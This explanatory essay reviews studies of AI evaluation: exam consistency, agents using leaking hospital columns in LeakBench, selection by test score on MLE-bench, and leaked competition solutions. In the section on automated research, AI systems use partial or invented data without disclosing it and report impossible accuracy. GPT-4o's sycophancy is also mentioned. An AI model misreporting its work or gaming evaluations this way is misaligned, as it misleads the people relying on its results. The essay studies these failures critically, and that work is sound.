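*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that are meant to be easy for people, and about four fifths of them were kept private. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

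The usual score is the share of single answers that are right. Kelly and colleagues also calculated a stricter one, the probability that a model gets all four questions in a group right on four tries each, which takes 16 right answers. If a model answered a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those tries, picked at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from c. This is 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. The score for a group is the product of its four results. A model that makes one mistake in a group's 24 answers is therefore 96% accurate on that group, but its strict score is only 33%.

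The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their strict scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. If mistakes were spread at random over all answers, an accuracy of 97% would give a strict score of about 61% (0.97 to the power of 16). The actual scores are higher because a model tends to fail the same questions repeatedly. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. The other half came from questions that it got right on only some tries, so a user who checked the model once could easily miss the problem.

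Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 points lower than GPT-6.2 Astra on single-try accuracy, but 29.4 points lower on the strict score.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the strict score does not estimate reliability on everyday questions. The exam also does not show that people are more reliable than models. Human testers, working without calculators or other tools, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' accuracy, and nobody tested how often people could get all 16 answers right.

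### Agents that choose leaking columns

Language models also build prediction models. An agent is a language model that can run code and respond to the results, so a user can give it a dataset and a goal and let it build the model on its own. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents avoid using information recorded after the moment of prediction.

The agents had to build a model that predicts which hospital patients will die. The main experiment used artificial records, designed so that leakage would matter about as much as in real hospital data. Three kinds of information became available only after admission: the length of the stay, the procedures performed, and complications in hospital. In one condition, Bao and colleagues told the agents to maximise the AUC and didn't say when the model would make its prediction. In another, they also told the agents to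 predict at admission and use nothing recorded later. The table shows how many runs used at least one leaking column.

| Model | Test date | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V3 | August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

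A third current model, Claude Fable 5.1, used no leaking columns in either condition, but Bao and colleagues tested it in only a single chat run. Zero leaks in ten runs is also compatible with a true leak rate of up to 31%. The newer models seem to follow the instruction better, but the full logs from August are missing and the testing software changed between the two dates, so the models may not account for all of the improvement.

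When the agents weren't given the instruction, they broke no rule, so Bao and colleagues blame an incomplete objective and make no claim about the agents' intentions. A careful statistician would still have asked when the hospital needed the prediction.

#### Why the AUC barely changes

The leaking columns raised one simple baseline model's area under the precision-recall curve from 0.27 to 0.45. This area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, where precision is the share of flagged patients who die and recall is the share of deaths that the model flags. Random guessing would score about 0.08, because 8% of the patients die.

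The AUC changed much less. For one agent, it was 0.86 with the leaks and 0.78 without them, and neither figure looks suspicious. In real records of 430,731 hospital admissions, leakage raised the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.38 but the AUC by only 0.07.

The two measures differ because few patients die. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients die, and two models each flag 100 of those deaths. The first also flags 5% of the survivors, or 490 people, so its precision is 17%. The second flags 1% of the survivors, or 98 people, so its precision is 51%. Doctors would notice the difference in precision, but the AUC depends on the share of survivors flagged, which differs by only four percentage points.

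### Tracing where each column came from

Bao and colleagues' provenance check ignores the score and asks when each input became known. Every original column gets a label A, which is 1 if its value is available at the moment of prediction and 0 if it isn't. A column calculated from others gets the lowest of their labels:

A(new column) = min(A₁, A₂, …, Aₖ).

If an agent combines age (1) and length of stay (0) into a "risk score", the new column gets a 0 and fails the check. A column also fails if the agent doesn't declare the column's inputs.

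A simpler filter that looks for suspicious column names caught the leak in all ten runs of one test, but in none after the researchers renamed the columns. The provenance check caught it every time. A program can then delete the flagged columns and retrain the model. Bao and colleagues also let an agent revise its own work using feedback from the check, but concluded that automatic deletion was enough for this task.

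The check made no errors in 90 test cases, but it was given correct labels. In a real hospital, someone who knows the records has to write those labels. No independent clinical experts have confirmed the labels that Bao and colleagues gave to their real data. The check also doesn't verify what the agent declares, so a false account of a column's origin would pass. It doesn't cover leaks that the agent's code introduces while preparing the data, such as by using all rows to select columns. Bao and colleagues call LeakBench an audit tool rather than a validated benchmark.

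### Choosing which model to submit

An agent that tries hundreds of models also has to choose which one to submit. MLE-bench tests agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions and measures how often their submissions would have earned a medal against the human contestants. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) used a better search method to raise the medal rate on an easier version of the benchmark from 39.6% to 47.7%. They also found that medal rates would have been 9 to 13 points higher if the agents had chosen their final submissions by test score instead of validation score. Choosing by validation score therefore seemed to lower the medal rate by at least as much as the better search had raised it.

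Part of those 9 to 13 points is luck in the test scores, which even a perfect validation method could not recover.

The gap looked like overfitting, especially since longer searches could make the final submission worse. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a later study by several of the same researchers, points to a different cause. Earlier agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores, so a model could win because it had an easy split or because a bug in its scoring code produced a perfect result.

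Hambardzumyan and colleagues instead split the labelled data once, into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final model. A separate program did the scoring, and the agents never saw the labels in the last two parts. The table shows the average percentile the agents would have reached among human contestants.

| Who scored the models | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
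|---|---|---|
| The agents, on their own splits | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| A separate program, on fixed hidden data | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Test results kept improving as the search went on, even when the final model was chosen on the data that guided the search. If the agents had overfitted those data, the results should have got worse. Choosing on the untouched 10% instead made little difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy, inconsistent scoring had caused the earlier decline. This fits Bertran and colleagues' finding that research agents rarely overfit when they see only validation scores. But the new procedure fixed the splits and took scoring away from the agents at the same time, so the comparison can't show which change helped more.

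### Papers that leave out the data

Some systems go further and run a whole research project, from idea to finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They asked the systems to build models that work out a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, a task they invented so that no answers could be in the training text.

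Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems would peek at the test answers by reversing 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A model that has learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70% on these labels, so a clearly higher score means that something is wrong. Each system completed 20 projects, and neither peeked at the test answers.

In some projects, however, the agents tested their models on other data. Agent Laboratory used only part of the dataset in one project and made up its own data in another, apparently to save time, and neither paper mentioned it. The AI Scientist v2 used partial or invented data in five projects, and its papers sometimes left this out. Three of the five reported 100% accuracy. A reader who knew about the reversed labels would see that this was impossible, but with an ordinary dataset the same score would look like success.

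Both systems also chose between experiments partly by test score. Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five candidate projects, then swapped the projects' test results so that the one with the worst training and validation results had the best test results. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that project before the swap, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. The systems' designers had let the selection step see the test results, so in every project the software repeats the familiar mistake of choosing by test score.

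Reading the finished papers did little to reveal such faults. Luo and colleagues had another language model judge whether projects contained a given fault, which half of them did. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, and 74% when it also saw the code and logs. For data leakage, its accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%. Even with the code and logs, it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. The researchers had also planted many of the faults, including the leakage, so faults that occur naturally may be harder to find. Reading the papers alone would not have exposed the errors in the civil war studies either.

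### Which failures are new?

For comparison, Bao and colleagues ran a simple program, with no language model, that repeatedly adds whichever column most improves the validation score. It selected all three leaking columns in all ten runs, and did so again when they replaced the AUC with the area under the precision-recall curve. The agents' leakage therefore doesn't need an explanation specific to language models, because any method that maximises a validation score will favour a leaking column. Similarly, GPT-4o became more sycophantic when OpenAI trained it on users' approval.

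An agent has one advantage over the simple program, because it can read column names and may know that a hospital records the length of a stay at discharge. The current models evidently could use such knowledge, since one instruction stopped the leakage in the September runs. In a very small test with a weaker model, the agent used leaking columns in three of five runs with the original names and in all five usable runs with meaningless or misleading names.

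Other failures require abilities that a simple optimiser lacks, such as looking up the answers, or inventing a dataset and then writing a paper that doesn't disclose that the data were invented. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that many agents search the web while they work or draw on stored solutions to past competitions. Unless their developers prevent it, they may find the winning solution to the competition that is being used to test them. Narayanan's team also looked up answers in the Flickr contest, but they did so on purpose and told the organisers, whereas an agent's developers may not know that it has happened.

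Solutions can leak even when the tested competition is excluded by name. Kaggle hosted two rounds of a mathematical olympiad for AI, and one of the best solutions to the second round reused code from the winner of the first. An agent tested on the first round could therefore find part of the answer in the stored solutions to the second. Partly because of such concerns, MLE-bench's leaderboard has stopped accepting new submissions. The best medal rate on the benchmark had risen from 17% in late 2024 to over 60% in early 2026, and it is unclear how much of the rise came from leaked solutions.

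Jin and colleagues built a benchmark of 160 competitions with a stricter split. They held out 12 for testing and let the agent learn only from the other 148, none of which could have been influenced by the 12. These lessons more than doubled the agent's average score, so experience with similar problems can help a great deal without this kind of leakage. But the split controls only what the agent reads while it works, and its language model may already have trained on the winning solutions to all 160.
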